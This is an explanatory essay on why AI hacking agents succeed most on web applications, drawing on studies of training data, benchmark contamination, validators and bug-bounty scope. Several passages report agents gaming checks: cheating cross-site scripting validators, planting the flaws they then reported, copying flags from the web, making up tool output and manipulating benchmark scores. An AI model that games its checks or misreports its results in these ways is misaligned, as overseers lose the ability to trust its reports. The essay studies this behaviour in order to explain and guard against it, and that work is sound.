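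These are programming mistakes, so better programming should fix many of them. Koyalwar cautions, however, that a failed run may mean that the model lacked the ability or only that it did not use it that time. In the successful runs, the models usually guessed the flaw from familiar signs, with remarks such as "this is classic SSRF". He attributes this to what they had read on the public internet, which suggests that training data explains the successes better than development skill does.

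### Do coding scores predict web exploitation?

If web development skill explains why autonomous systems hack web applications well, their success on web targets should rise with general coding ability. Dhakal and colleagues kept Codex the same and changed the model. Codex solved 67.3% of XBOW's exercises with GPT-5, 79.8% with GPT-5.2 and 92.3% with GPT-5.5. The researchers allowed the newer models to spend more, but GPT-5.5 still solved 89 of the 104 exercises for under $0.75 each. XBOW's own agent also missed far fewer flaws with GPT-5.5 than with GPT-5.

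Newer models are better at almost everything. They reason better, work for longer and are trained on more recent security writing, so improvement across generations does not show that coding skill is the cause. A better test would compare models of similar age that differ mainly in how much coding they have learned.

Two such comparisons are discouraging, though neither covers web challenges alone. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) tests a model specialised in code, which solved 25% of the 40 challenges in Cybench, while comparable models solved 17–27%. Cybench also includes cryptography and reverse engineering. *Feyospace-v1* (2026) compares two models that received extra coding training from the same starting point. On another mixed set of challenges, one model's score fell from about 20% to 5%, while the other's rose to 23%.

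*The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026), a review of published tests, offers more support for this explanation. Putting a model in an agent system raised scores in every category, with the largest gains in web challenges. We would expect this if the ability to write and run scripts matters more on the web, but quick feedback could also explain it.

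Coding scores are an unreliable measure of coding skill. *Vibe Coding* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0% on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, but 80.0% on SWE-Bench Pro. It also cites the evaluator METR, which found that two earlier models had manipulated the scoring in more than 30% of runs. A weak link between coding scores and web exploitation could therefore reflect flaws in the scores, even if coding skill does help with exploitation.

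### Models also write C

Coding skill alone cannot explain why agents did best on web applications, because models also write C code. In *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, Willison (2026) reports security researcher Thomas Ptacek's prediction that people will find many serious flaws just by pointing a coding agent at source code. Ptacek's argument applies equally to web applications and other software.

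The view also depends on web hacking being closer to web development than memory exploitation is to writing C, which seems plausible. Web attackers work with requests, cookies and database commands, which web developers handle every day, whereas C programmers rarely need the memory addresses that an attacker has to work out to exploit a buffer overflow.

This version explains an early lead better than a lasting one. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and browser, and it attributed the model's abilities to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If the same improvements eventually let models write memory exploits, closeness to web development explains only why models learned to exploit web applications first.

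If this view is right, agents should also do well on unfamiliar, custom-written code, since a good developer can read an application without having seen it before. WordPress is a poor test of this because its code and documentation have been public for years. XBOW's exercises are public too. *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (2026) notes that XBOW does not release official solutions, but Dhakal and colleagues warn that models may still know how the exercises work.

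In Liu and colleagues' study, OpenHands reproduced 38.9% of the flaws in PHP applications but only 11.1% of those in applications written in TypeScript, a language web developers use widely. Liu and colleagues attribute the higher rate for PHP partly to its simpler syntax and partly to the many published examples of PHP exploits. The TypeScript applications may also have been harder to install, so a fair test would use custom applications that are already running, with login details supplied.

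## The case for abundant training data

Koyalwar thought that his models recognised familiar flaws because their training data included text from the public internet. People have been attacking websites for about thirty years and have published much of what they learned. If language models learned web hacking from this material, their stronger performance on web applications may come more from training on accounts of attacks than from skill at building websites.

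### What is public

OWASP and MITRE catalogue web flaws and publish guides to them, and bug-bounty platforms publish some of the reports companies have accepted. Practice sites let beginners attack prepared applications. PentesterLab, for example, has more than 700 labs on web hacking, code review and vulnerability analysis. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li et al., 2026) lists six hacking systems that use HackTricks, a free online handbook of attack techniques.

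After a capture-the-flag competition, players often publish write-ups explaining how they solved the challenges. One set that researchers use to train agents contains 6,188 write-ups from 543 competitions, according to He and colleagues. *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (2025) describes a collection of more than 10,000 write-ups from over 700 competitions.

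Web attacks may also be unusually easy to learn from text. The quotation mark that breaks the teapot shop's search box will break many other search boxes. A write-up of a memory exploit also teaches a general method, but its offsets and addresses usually apply to only one build of one program.

However, it is not clear that there is more public material on web hacking than on other areas. CTFKnow, a test of hacking techniques built from some of the 10,000 write-ups, has 1,996 questions. Only 218 concern web challenges, compared with 459 on memory exploitation and 638 on cryptography. The selection process may have reduced the web's share, because it screened out images and external links, and web write-ups may rely more on screenshots. Even so, there is also a large literature on memory flaws.

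In every field, much practical knowledge never becomes public. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* that commercial penetration tests produce confidential reports. Write-ups also tend to leave out failed attempts, so a model learns less about when to give up on an idea.

### Recall and general patterns

Training data could help an agent partly by teaching it about published flaws. Suppose an online teapot shop runs on popular e-commerce software with such a flaw. An agent might recognise the software from an error page, recall the flaw and send the request that exploits it. It can recall the flaw only if its model has read about that flaw in that software.

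If the shop's owner wrote the code, the agent has nothing to recall about it. It might still notice that the search box pastes a visitor's words into a database command, because it has read about many other programs with the same mistake and can apply that general pattern to new code.

Recall and general pattern learning predict different results on unpublished flaws. A model that relies on recall will miss all of them. A model that has learned a general pattern should still find a new flaw of a common kind, such as SQL injection in a custom-built shop, but should do less well on a kind that few people have described.

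To separate recall from general skill, suppose a model remembers the attack for a share r of published targets and has a chance g of solving any other target through general patterns and reasoning. Its success rate is then r + (1 − r)g on published targets, but only g on new targets of the same difficulty.

PentesterLab describes a test in which Eddie Zhang tried several AI systems on phpIPAM, a web application for managing network addresses. The application had a file inclusion flaw, which lets a visitor choose a file for the server to load. One autonomous agent failed to find the flaw in almost 12 hours. But when a simple program took models through the code file by file, almost every model spotted it on reaching the right file. Nobody had yet published this flaw, so training data could help only through general patterns. The training data view can still explain the result, because file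 inclusion flaws are well documented.

Recall can also fail on a published flaw. One exercise that Peng and colleagues used contains a flaw listed in the public CVE catalogue. In about 57% of runs, the agent named the right catalogue entry but could not build a working exploit. The models had apparently learned that the flaw existed, but not enough about it to exploit it.

### Contamination

Contamination means a benchmark's solutions are in a model's training data, so a high score may partly measure recall. Most popular benchmarks with web tasks are at some risk. The counts below for the last three come from *Cyber-Zero* (2025), which leaves out tasks its researchers could not get running.

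| Benchmark | Web tasks | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| XBOW's exercises | 104 of 104 | The exercises, but no official solutions |
| CVE-Bench | 40 of 40 | Descriptions of the real flaws, from 2023–2024 |
| NYU CTF Bench | 14 of 192 | Write-ups and code from competitions in 2017–2023 |
| Cybench | 8 of 40 | Challenges from competitions in 2022–2024 |
| InterCode-CTF | 2 of 91 | Challenges from the teaching site picoCTF |

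XBOW kept its exercises confidential until it released them in 2024. It also put a canary string in the files, a unique marker that AI developers can search for to exclude those files from training data. The marker works only if developers filter for it, and other people's write-ups of the exercises may not include it.

*CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) estimated how much old challenges inflate scores by running three models in two agent systems on NYU CTF Bench and in five live competitions in 2025, whose challenges were new. The agents solved an average of 14.4% of challenges on the benchmark and 6.3% in the live competitions. If the two sets were equally hard, g is 6.3% and r is (0.144 − 0.063)/(1 − 0.063), or about 9%. Recall would then account for more than half of the benchmark tasks that the agents solved. Public ratings suggest that the competitions were of similar difficulty, but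 these ratings are coarse. If the live challenges were harder, recall would account for less.

In another experiment, Lee and colleagues told two of the models not to use prior knowledge of the challenge. The models' combined total fell by 29%, from 49 solved tasks to 35, out of a possible 360. This is also a rough estimate, because a model cannot reliably ignore what it has learned and the instruction may have disrupted its reasoning in other ways.

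Agents that can search the web during a test can cheat more easily. Giving one agent a search tool raised its score from 12.6% to 24.1%, and its logs contained 71 attempts to cheat. In 63 of these, the agent copied a flag from an outside source. In one case, it installed the benchmark's package and read the flag from it. The survey by He and colleagues wrongly counts these 71 cases as flags recalled from training data and links them to the 29% fall.

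Peng and colleagues cite another symptom of contamination. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes made up a tool's output instead of running the tool, and occasionally the invented output contained the real flag. On InterCode-CTF it invented output in up to 38.4% of runs, and a solution leaked in 14.1%.

These studies included few web tasks, so it is unclear how much contamination inflates web scores. Web results now come mainly from XBOW's exercises, where models may have memorized methods even when the flags are new.

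### Do models know the web best?

CTFKnow tested five models from 2024 or earlier, and four of them did worse on multiple-choice questions about the web than on those about any other field. This is some evidence against training data as the explanation for the web lead, since we would then expect models to know more about web hacking than about other fields. GPT-4o answered 83% of the web questions correctly, compared with 88% on memory exploitation and 90% on reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does). The paper suggests that web knowledge is harder to learn from text because much of it concerns interactive tools and appears in other media. The web questions may also have been harder, since students who took a sample of the test did worse on them than on the memory exploitation questions.

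Agents have nevertheless done best on web tasks in some later tests. In *When LLMs Team Up* (2026), cooperating agents completed 64% of web challenges, 48% of memory exploitation challenges and 28% of cryptography challenges. The models and tasks differed from those in the earlier tests, so the comparison is loose, but it gives little support to the idea that agents do best where models have the most knowledge.

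If abundant training data explains agents' success, they should also find more of the flaws that people write about most. XBOW's many cross-site scripting finds on HackerOne seem to fit, since web tutorials cover that flaw heavily, but it is so common that any competent hunter would find many cases. A better test would compare the share of existing flaws of each kind that an agent finds, and adjust for difficulty, since simple flaws probably attract more tutorials.

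Peng and colleagues describe one case that fits the prediction about rare flaws. An exercise contained a cross-site scripting flaw that could only be exploited with an obscure script. The agent looked up advice on cross-site scripting, but the advice was not detailed enough to solve the exercise. The agent gradually began to treat the flaw as a different type.

### Giving agents more to read

Researchers can test the importance of knowledge more directly by giving a model more of it and measuring the change. In a 2024 experiment that He and colleagues describe, GPT-4 exploited 87% of 15 published flaws when it had their public descriptions, but only 7% without them. Part of the gain came from not having to find the flaws, because the descriptions showed where to look.

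A library of write-ups about other challenges is a better test of general patterns. The team behind CTFKnow built such a library for its own agent, CTFAgent. *CRAKEN* (2025) did the same with 1,298 write-ups, excluding those from the competition series that supplied its test. The table shows success with and without the library, using GPT-4 Turbo for CTFAgent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for CRAKEN:

| Field | CTFAgent, without | CTFAgent, with | CRAKEN, without | CRAKEN, with |
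|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 5.3% | 15.8% |
| Memory exploitation | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 12.8% | 17.9% |
| Reverse engineering | 13 of 27 | 19 of 27 | 29.4% | 33.3% |
| Cryptography | 6 of 19 | 11 of 19 | 15.4% | 11.5% |

CRAKEN's gain on the web is only two extra challenges out of 19, though it looks large. The other four models in its test gained nothing on web challenges, even though none had solved more than two of them. All four did slightly worse on memory exploitation with the library than without it. Something the write-ups did not cover seems to have made the web challenges hard.

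Results on XBOW's exercises are also discouraging. Peng and colleagues ran six agents on 22 of them, with and without the knowledge base that each agent's developers had supplied. Four agents scored higher without it, including Cruiser, which rose from 42 points to 57. Cruiser's knowledge base contained sample passwords, and the agent relied on them so heavily that it failed to get past simple login pages. Other agents followed advice about the wrong kind of flaw, and most rarely consulted their knowledge bases.

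Two agents did benefit. One, CTFSOLVER, ran ready-made test scripts from its library against every page it found, which helped it with the exercise based on a published flaw. This is also a form of recall, but the knowledge is stored outside the model. *Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation* (2026) similarly found that a library of verified attack knowledge was critical for getting exploits to run. Without it, two systems often failed on details such as memory offsets.

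The value of added knowledge may also shrink as models improve. When Deng and colleagues gave PentestGPT, running on GPT-4o, missing documentation for its hacking tools, its score on XBOW's exercises rose from 27% to 38%. Simply replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 raised it to 42%. They conclude that such documentation mostly compensated for gaps in older models' knowledge.

### Training on write-ups

Another approach is to train the model itself on security material. *Cyber-Zero* used write-ups to generate 9,464 practice sessions, in which one language model played a competitor and another played the computer's command line. Training on these sessions raised the average score of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, from 22.0% to 33.4% across three benchmarks. A smaller model's score on InterCode-CTF fell from 60.4% to 58.2% when it trained on a tenth of the challenges, but rose to 73.6% when it trained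 on all of them.

*Cyber-Zero* also tested two models that other researchers had trained for software engineering. The larger one scored 12.7%, compared with 23.2% for a general-purpose model from the same family. This suggests that practice at fixing software does not automatically carry over to hacking, which counts against the web development view. But the smaller one failed completely because it could not follow the instructions, so the training may have damaged general abilities in both.

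These experiments show that training on security text can make a model better at hacking, but they don't show that it helps most with web hacking. Only 24 of the 323 benchmark tasks were web challenges. He et al. also warn that a model trained on write-ups may be learning the style of particular competitions, which would inflate its scores on tests from the same source.

Extra documentation made less difference with a stronger model. *When Skills Don't Help* (Chacko, Islam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 180 runs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 15 challenges in web hacking, memory corruption, reverse engineering and cryptography. The agent received between 55 and 4,147 lines of documentation. It succeeded in 35 of 45 runs with the least documentation and 39 of 45 with the most, a difference that could be due to chance. The model may already have known enough to solve most of the challenges. Chacko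 and colleagues favour the explanation that the agent's tools returned precise results within seconds, so it could learn by trying things what it would otherwise have had to read.

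## The case for quick and certain feedback

Brendan Dolan-Gavitt of XBOW gave another reason for agents' success at hacking. In the discussion that frontpage reproduces, he called hacking a good use for AI because "exploits serve as hard evidence that the LLM can't fake". A language model can write a convincing report of a flaw that does not exist, and Dolan-Gavitt said the developer of curl, a widely used file-transfer program, had received a flood of such reports. A model would find it much harder to fake a secret string that only the teapot shop's database contains.

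On this view, web applications suit agents because their responses are quick, readable and checkable, so agents can try thousands of ideas and discard the failures without human help.

### Why models should not judge their own exploits

In a talk at the Black Hat security conference, *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, Dolan-Gavitt (2025) compared searching for flaws to testing for a rare disease. If one person in 10,000 has the disease and the test is right 99% of the time, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because false positives far outnumber true ones. Flaws are rare too, so a judge that is usually right can still produce mostly false alarms.

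In an invented example, an agent reports 1,000 possible flaws, of which 50 are real. A language model that judges them might pass 90% of the real flaws and 10% of the false ones. A strict check might pass 80% of the real flaws but only 0.1% of the false ones.

| Judge | Real flaws passed | False flaws passed | Share of passed reports that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 45 | 95 | 32% |
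| Strict check | 40 | About 1 | 98% |

A reviewer would read 140 reports from the language model to find 45 flaws, or 41 from the strict check to find 40. If a share p of candidates is real, and a judge passes a share s of the real ones and f of the false ones, the share of passed reports that are real is ps / (ps + (1 − p)f). When p is small, f matters most. A language model that passed every real flaw would still pass 95 false ones. The share of the strict check's reports that are real also falls as flaws become rarer. If only 5 of the 1,000 candidates were real, it would pass 4 real flaws and 1 false one.

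*Ulysses* (Oke, Kotalwar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes possible web flaws from other tools and tries to exploit them. On a set of small test programs, about half of the candidates from two scanners were real. When agents judged their own exploits, only 42% of the ones they accepted were real, and for a simpler agent the figure was 19%. Both were less accurate than the scanners' original lists. With an external check the figure was 100% by construction, because the system accepted only what the check had confirmed.

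An agent that can run commands can still wrongly conclude that an attack worked. Dolan-Gavitt showed a case in which an agent misplaced a quotation mark in a command, read the password file on its own computer and concluded that it had broken into the target.

His remedy was to have the agent supply evidence and let ordinary code check it. He added that this might change, since Google and OpenAI had won gold at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with models that checked their own work. XBOW was less strict in practice than the talk suggests. It wrote that its validators sometimes used a language model and sometimes a purpose-built program.

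Ziegler (2026), in *We Ran 1,060 Autonomous Attacks. Here's What the Industry Gets Wrong*, says that deterministic logic makes the decision and that XBOW reports no false positives. The second claim, like XBOW's similar claim about its HackerOne reports, is plausible only if it means that each exploit had the effect XBOW described.

### How validators work

The right check depends on the kind of flaw. This table draws on the methods that Dolan-Gavitt and Oke and colleagues describe:

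| Flaw | How a validator can confirm it | Possible without the owner's help? |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | A browser opens the page and the script runs | Yes |
| Open redirect | A link to the target's site ends at an address the tester controls | Yes |
| Cache poisoning | A later, ordinary request still gets the harmful version | Yes |
| Path traversal and other file reads | The agent returns a secret from a protected file | Only with a weaker check |
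| SQL injection | The agent returns a secret from the database | Only with a weaker check |
| Server-side request forgery | The agent returns a secret from an internal server | Only with a weaker check |
| Remote code execution | The target's server connects to a machine the tester controls | Yes |

For cross-site scripting, the agent submits the address of the affected page. A program opens the page in a headless browser, which is a browser without a window, and watches for a pop-up containing a chosen message. The pop-up shows that the script ran, because a script can also appear in a page's text without running, for example when the shop displays it as part of a review. The program also checks that the pop-up came from the target's site.

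Before the test, the owner plants a long random string in a file, a database record or a page on an internal server. Like the flag in a capture-the-flag challenge, this string can confirm a flaw that lets an attacker read private data.

A callback is a connection from the target's server to a machine the tester monitors. It can confirm that the server ran a command or fetched an address chosen by the attacker. Oke and colleagues ran the agent and the target on separate machines and blocked the agent from contacting the program that listened for callbacks, so only the target could trigger one.

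A bug hunter can't plant a secret on a company's live server, so XBOW needed other ways to confirm the bugs it found on HackerOne. For SQL injection, its validator could require the agent to supply two requests, one that should make the database pause for one second and one that should make it pause for five. The validator then sent both and timed the responses. Older scanners also use timing, but a language model can adapt its requests to the target, for example by encoding them in the form the site expects.

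Making these weaker checks stricter reduces false alarms but can miss more real flaws. To confirm that an agent can read private files, a validator could accept any response that looks like a server's password file, which would let through some mistakes. It could instead require a script that fetches any file the validator chooses. An agent is much less likely to pass this test by accident, but one that has found a real flaw may fail to write the script.

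A check also reveals little about how the agent got in. An agent might return the right secret by exploiting a different flaw from the one a benchmark is testing. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) therefore compares the address the agent attacked with the address in a reference exploit. A bug hunter doesn't need this step because any genuine route counts. But validators can also wrongly confirm a vulnerability when the owner intended the behavior. Dolan-Gavitt gave the example of software for home storage devices, which often lets users read any file on the server by design. He also listed access-control and logic flaws as hard to check automatically.

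### Validators at scale

Automatic checks let XBOW attack far more software than its staff could have reviewed. The company selected web applications from Docker Hub, a public library of packaged software, and planted secrets in them. It then attacked each one 100 times for each of four groups of flaws. By August 2025 it had reported 174 flaws and had about 650 more waiting. According to Dolan-Gavitt, the hardest part to automate was finding the maintainers and sending them reports.

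Cross-site scripting made up 52% of the reported flaws and SQL injection less than 1%. XBOW could check for both, so a better validator was probably not the only reason it reported so many cross-site scripting flaws. The large number fits Dolan-Gavitt's explanation that cross-site scripting is very common. The comparison is imperfect because XBOW tried SQL injection only on applications that used a database.

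### Agents that cheat the check

Dolan-Gavitt described three times a model cheated his cross-site scripting validator. In one, the validator did not check that the agent had submitted an ordinary web address. The agent submitted a line of script instead, and the browser ran it without involving the target. In another, Dolan-Gavitt had switched off the browser rule that keeps one site's scripts away from another site's pages, and the model used this to rewrite the browser's history. In the third, the model exploited a rule that accepted a message in the browser's log as evidence.

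Cheating gets easier when the agent has more access. Lyu, Shieh and colleagues (2026), in *RECEIPT*, studied Claude Code as it looked for cross-site scripting in applications whose source code and server it could reach. It sometimes wrote its script straight into the database, or changed the application's code to create the flaw it then reported. The researchers added safeguards one at a time and ran each version on 27 applications:

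| Check | Reports | Real flaws | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent judges its own work | 11 | 5 | 45% |
| A browser must run the script | 111 | 10 | 9% |
| The test also uses a fresh copy of the application | 67 | 13 | 19% |
| The victim can also take only ordinary browser actions | 32 | 14 | 44% |
| The attacker also has only an attacker's account | 14 | 14 | 100% |

Adding only the browser check made the results much less reliable, because it gave the agent a specific check to cheat. So Dolan-Gavitt's claim that a model cannot fake an exploit is true only if the model cannot tamper with the check. Some of this cheating would have been impossible on HackerOne, where XBOW's agent had no access to the companies' servers.

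The table also contains the best direct evidence that reliable feedback helps agents find flaws, in addition to helping people sort through the reports. With the same agent and model, the number of real flaws found rose from 5 to 14. Lyu and colleagues explain that an agent judging its own work often convinced itself that it had succeeded and stopped looking. On a larger set of 50 applications, the agent found 10 real flaws using its own judgment and 30 with the full check, at $20 or less per application. Of those 30, 24 were previously unknown.

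A reliable check still doesn't help with a flaw that the agent never tries to exploit. On 45 targets with known cross-site scripting flaws, the agent found the known flaw in only 36%. The researchers attributed the misses to problems with exploration, such as failing to identify the faulty code or to build an exploit for it.

### Success as a training signal

A check that confirms an exploit can also help train the next model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the actions in successful attempts more likely. The check can supply the reward, which is 1 if the exploit works and 0 if it doesn't.

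A common reinforcement learning method scores each attempt by subtracting its group's average reward from its own. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25, so each success scores +0.75 and each failure scores −0.25. If all 16 fail, every attempt scores zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Reinforcement learning therefore needs tasks that the model can sometimes solve, and simple web flaws probably met that condition earlier than full memory exploits did. It also needs an accurate check for success, since rewarding false successes would train the model to produce more of them.

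*Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) used this approach for privilege escalation on Linux, in which an ordinary user gains administrator access. The model first learned from demonstrations, then practised on its own. During practice, it received its main reward when a program verified that the model had administrator access. Some versions added a bonus for efficiency, but only if the attack succeeded.

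*Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler use of checkable success. The researchers built 658 working capture-the-flag challenges and trained models on 486 runs that had been verified by execution. Scores on three benchmarks rose by up to 9.9 percentage points. XBOW wrote that its HackerOne run had helped it collect traces to "reinforce" its models, but it did not explain how.

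None of this gives web applications a clear advantage. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on Xiaomi's language models, describes reinforcement learning in which the model had to trigger real memory flaws. The cases came from OSS-Fuzz, a service that continuously tests open-source programs for crashes. It supplies tens of thousands of confirmed flaws, a volume the report calls "unmatched by other security tasks". Oke and colleagues' set of real web flaws has 25, and they had to deploy an application for each one. If plentiful, checkable practice mattered most, we might expect models to be better at triggering memory flaws than at exploiting web flaws.

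### What a failed attempt reveals

A validator shows whether an agent has succeeded. On the web, an agent can often learn from failure too. Sajadi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AXE* that first attempts often fail because a request lacks a login, a field or a value that the site generates. Their system sends a request and uses the response to revise its plan.

AXE exploited 30% of the 40 flaws in CVE-Bench within five attempts, compared with 10% for earlier systems. Most of that difference probably came from giving AXE the source code, the type of flaw and the approximate location of the faulty code, none of which the earlier systems received. A single agent with the same information as AXE exploited 17.5%.

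Ziegler describes an attack that relied on detailed feedback and that XBOW's agent completed in 17.5 minutes. A practice site had encrypted a cookie, and the agent noticed that the site returned different errors for different kinds of damaged cookie. This weakness, called a padding oracle, lets an attacker work out the cookie's contents one byte at a time. Each byte has 256 possible values and the cipher worked on 16-byte blocks, so an attacker needs at most 256 × 16 = 4,096 guesses per block. If the site gave only a single yes or no for the whole block, there would be 256^16 possibilities, or about 3.4 × 10^38.

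Guessing a randomised memory address is more like the second case, because a crash does not reveal whether the guess was close.

Some web flaws are also hard to observe. In another of Ziegler's examples, XBOW's agent could make a server fetch data but could not see the result. The agent got the server to turn a private file's contents into the colours of an image, which the agent could download and decode. This took 48 steps. An agent can sometimes create feedback that the target does not provide.

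Feedback is less useful before the agent has found the right place to attack. A page without a flaw returns an ordinary response, which gives no hint about where to look next. Oke and colleagues' system exploited 10 of 25 real flaws when it knew the type of flaw and the affected component, but only 4 when it had to find the flaw itself. The same kind of check was available in both cases, so Oke and colleagues concluded that locating flaws was the main bottleneck. In one failed run, the system found the faulty code but wrongly assumed that a safety check elsewhere in the application protected it.

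XBOW's *War Stories with Brendan Dolan-Gavitt* takes the opposite position, that the biggest challenge is now proving flaws rather than finding them. Koyalwar's failed runs fit this position better, since nearly all of his agents attacked the right flaw but failed to complete the attack. The disagreement may come mostly from differences in the targets. Finding a flaw is probably harder than proving it in a large application with many pages, and easier in a small one.

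### Memory exploits and hidden state

If readable feedback matters, agents should get stuck on memory exploits at the steps where the program reveals least. *Where Do LLM Agents Fail in Binary Exploitation?*, a poster by Fujiwara, Nishizaka and Sugiyama at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, tested Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, and Codex, running GPT-5.3, on 28 capture-the-flag challenges. All the challenges involved compiled programs and came from competitions held after the models' training data ended. Each agent had up to three one-hour attempts, and two experts read the logs of the failed runs.

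| Stage reached | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Found the flaw | 27 | 26 |
| Showed that it could trigger the flaw | 26 | 26 |
| Leaked a memory address | 15 | 18 |
| Gained useful control over memory | 12 | 19 |
| Captured the flag | 11 | 16 |

The agents failed most often at leaking an address, a step that ASLR usually makes necessary. Claude Code never obtained an address in 13 of its 17 failed challenges, and Codex never obtained one in 10 of its 12. When the agents did leak an address, they usually solved the challenge. Claude Code solved 11 of 15 such challenges, and Codex solved 16 of 18.

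Fujiwara and colleagues found two common patterns in the failures. Sometimes an agent tried to go straight from the flaw to controlling the program. In one challenge, Codex overwrote an address that determined which instruction ran next, but it had no valid address to put there, so the program crashed and Codex had to redesign the exploit.

In other cases, triggering the flaw damaged the program's records of which memory was free, so later steps failed for reasons the agent could not see. In one such challenge, Claude Code kept repeating the same approach because it did not recognise that its first step had caused the problem.

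The researchers blame hidden runtime state, meaning the arrangement and condition of the program's memory while it runs. A web application's database is also hidden from an outside attacker, but the server's responses usually reveal something about it, whereas a crashed program may return nothing.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it directly. Fujiwara and colleagues inferred it partly from the agents' success with many kinds of flaw. They also did not run the agents on web challenges, so their results can't show how much of the difficulty is specific to memory exploits.

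Two follow-up experiments suggest that much of the difficulty was temporary. When the researchers doubled the time limit on the unsolved challenges, Claude Code's total rose from 11 to 16 and Codex's from 16 to 23 out of 28. Some of this gain may have come from the second attempt itself. Even so, Codex's result seems to conflict with the researchers' conclusion that ASLR remains an effective barrier even when agents have more time.

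For eight of the hardest challenges, each agent also received the logs of its own failed attempts, and the success rate per attempt rose from 2% to 26%. The agents had already seen everything in the logs, so their earlier failures apparently came partly from not using feedback they had received, and not only from hidden state.

One case from a real competition is closer to a direct test. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) describes an agent trying to exploit a flaw in the Linux kernel. It needed to place its own data in memory that the kernel had just freed, but it chose kinds of data that the kernel stores elsewhere. After a human expert explained how the memory was arranged, the agent chose a suitable kind, and the resulting exploit won the competition. The missing information about memory clearly mattered, although the expert also suggested which technique to use.

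### A crash is easy to check too

Automatic checks also exist outside the web. For decades, testers have found memory flaws by feeding a program unusual input and waiting for it to crash. They can also compile the program with a sanitizer, a tool that stops the program when it misuses memory and reports what went wrong. This check takes little time and needs no language model.

CyberGym, a benchmark of memory flaws in real programs, gives agents quick and certain feedback. According to *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026), the agent submits an input and learns whether the program crashed. It can then revise the input and try again. The final input must crash the vulnerable version but not the patched one.

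*MiMo-V2.6* argues that comparing the versions before and after a patch can give the wrong result. A correct input may crash both if the patch was incomplete, and unrelated changes between them can also affect the outcome. Its own check compares the crash's type and location with those in the original sanitizer report. *MiMo-V2.6* states that such a check must be "accurate, deterministic, and cheap". Dolan-Gavitt wanted the same qualities in a web validator, so being able to check success cannot by itself explain why agents did better on the web.

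Defenders of the feedback explanation can reply that a crash is only the start of an exploit. An agent that reads the secret from the teapot shop's database has already done the harm an attacker wants, but an agent that crashes the shop's image-resizing program still has to take control of the program.

Agents often stop at a crash. *CyberBinGym* (2026) examined tasks in which at least some exploits had succeeded, and found that Codex got no further than a crash on 2 of them, Claude on 13 and Kimi on 17. On one flaw in Arrow, a data-processing library, Kimi corrupted the program's memory. The crash did not show that a full exploit was possible, and Kimi concluded that the corruption could not affect anything useful. Codex started from the same flaw, gained control over memory and captured the flag.

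However, people can build checks for the later stages too. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) divides the exploitation of 41 flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, into 16 steps. To test whether an agent can read any part of memory, for example, the grader puts a random number somewhere in memory, has the agent's exploit read it and compares the answer. An agent could submit its work any number of times and see which steps it had completed.

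Public models routinely crashed V8 but rarely got much further. Among them, only GPT-5.5 ran its own code, and it did so on one flaw. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did so on 18 of the 41 flaws with the same tools and feedback, so the difference between models mattered more than having a check. Lee and Brumley also tried coaching the agents during their runs, which helped some models and hurt others.

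Feedback may still matter, because the grader showed which steps had worked but not why the others had failed, whereas a web server's error message often gives some clue about the cause. The grader also depended on a modified copy of V8, which an attacker would not have when attacking someone else's browser.

More recent agents have also overcome some of the obstacles in Fujiwara and colleagues' study. *Aftershock* (2026) reports that agents turned old Linux kernel flaws into exploits that gave an Android app greater privileges. They succeeded despite randomised kernel addresses and several other protections, and used some techniques that appeared to be new. Poor feedback probably made memory exploits harder for earlier agents, but by November 2026 it was not stopping the best agents.

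## The case for a biased mix of targets

The simplest explanation for the lead in web vulnerabilities is that companies mostly pointed their early agents at websites. An agent that attacks only websites will find only web flaws, however good it might be at attacking browsers or operating systems.

Websites are convenient to attack. They are already running, so an agent needs only an address, whereas someone testing a desktop program or a router first has to obtain it and set it up. Bug bounties also give outsiders permission to attack live sites, which is usually illegal without it. One company can attack thousands of sites at once.

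Cost alone could skew the results. Suppose a company splits its budget equally between websites and other software, and a website costs a tenth as much to test as any other target. The company will test ten websites for each target of another kind, so about 91% of its targets will be websites. These figures are invented, but installation was a large obstacle for the agents that Liu and colleagues tested, and a bug hunter attacking a live website doesn't have to install it.

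### The make-up of bug bounties

Bug bounties leaned towards the web long before agents took part. *Understanding the Heterogeneity of Contributors in Bug Bounty Programs* (2017) examined 82 programmes active in August 2015 and found that most covered web or mobile applications. These programmes generally paid less than those for browsers and operating systems. According to IBM, web applications also accounted for most of the reports that the bounty platform Bugcrowd received in 2020.

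The pattern has lasted. In the survey for HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report* (2025), 96% of researchers said they tested web applications, compared with 14% for desktop software. The *2026 Report* (2026) from YesWeHack, another bounty platform, describes a similar survey of 245 hunters. Of these, 98% were comfortable testing web applications and 78% APIs, but only 9% desktop software and 8% hardware. YesWeHack calls web applications and APIs the backbone of modern bounty scopes, and says desktop software and hardware offer relatively few opportunities.

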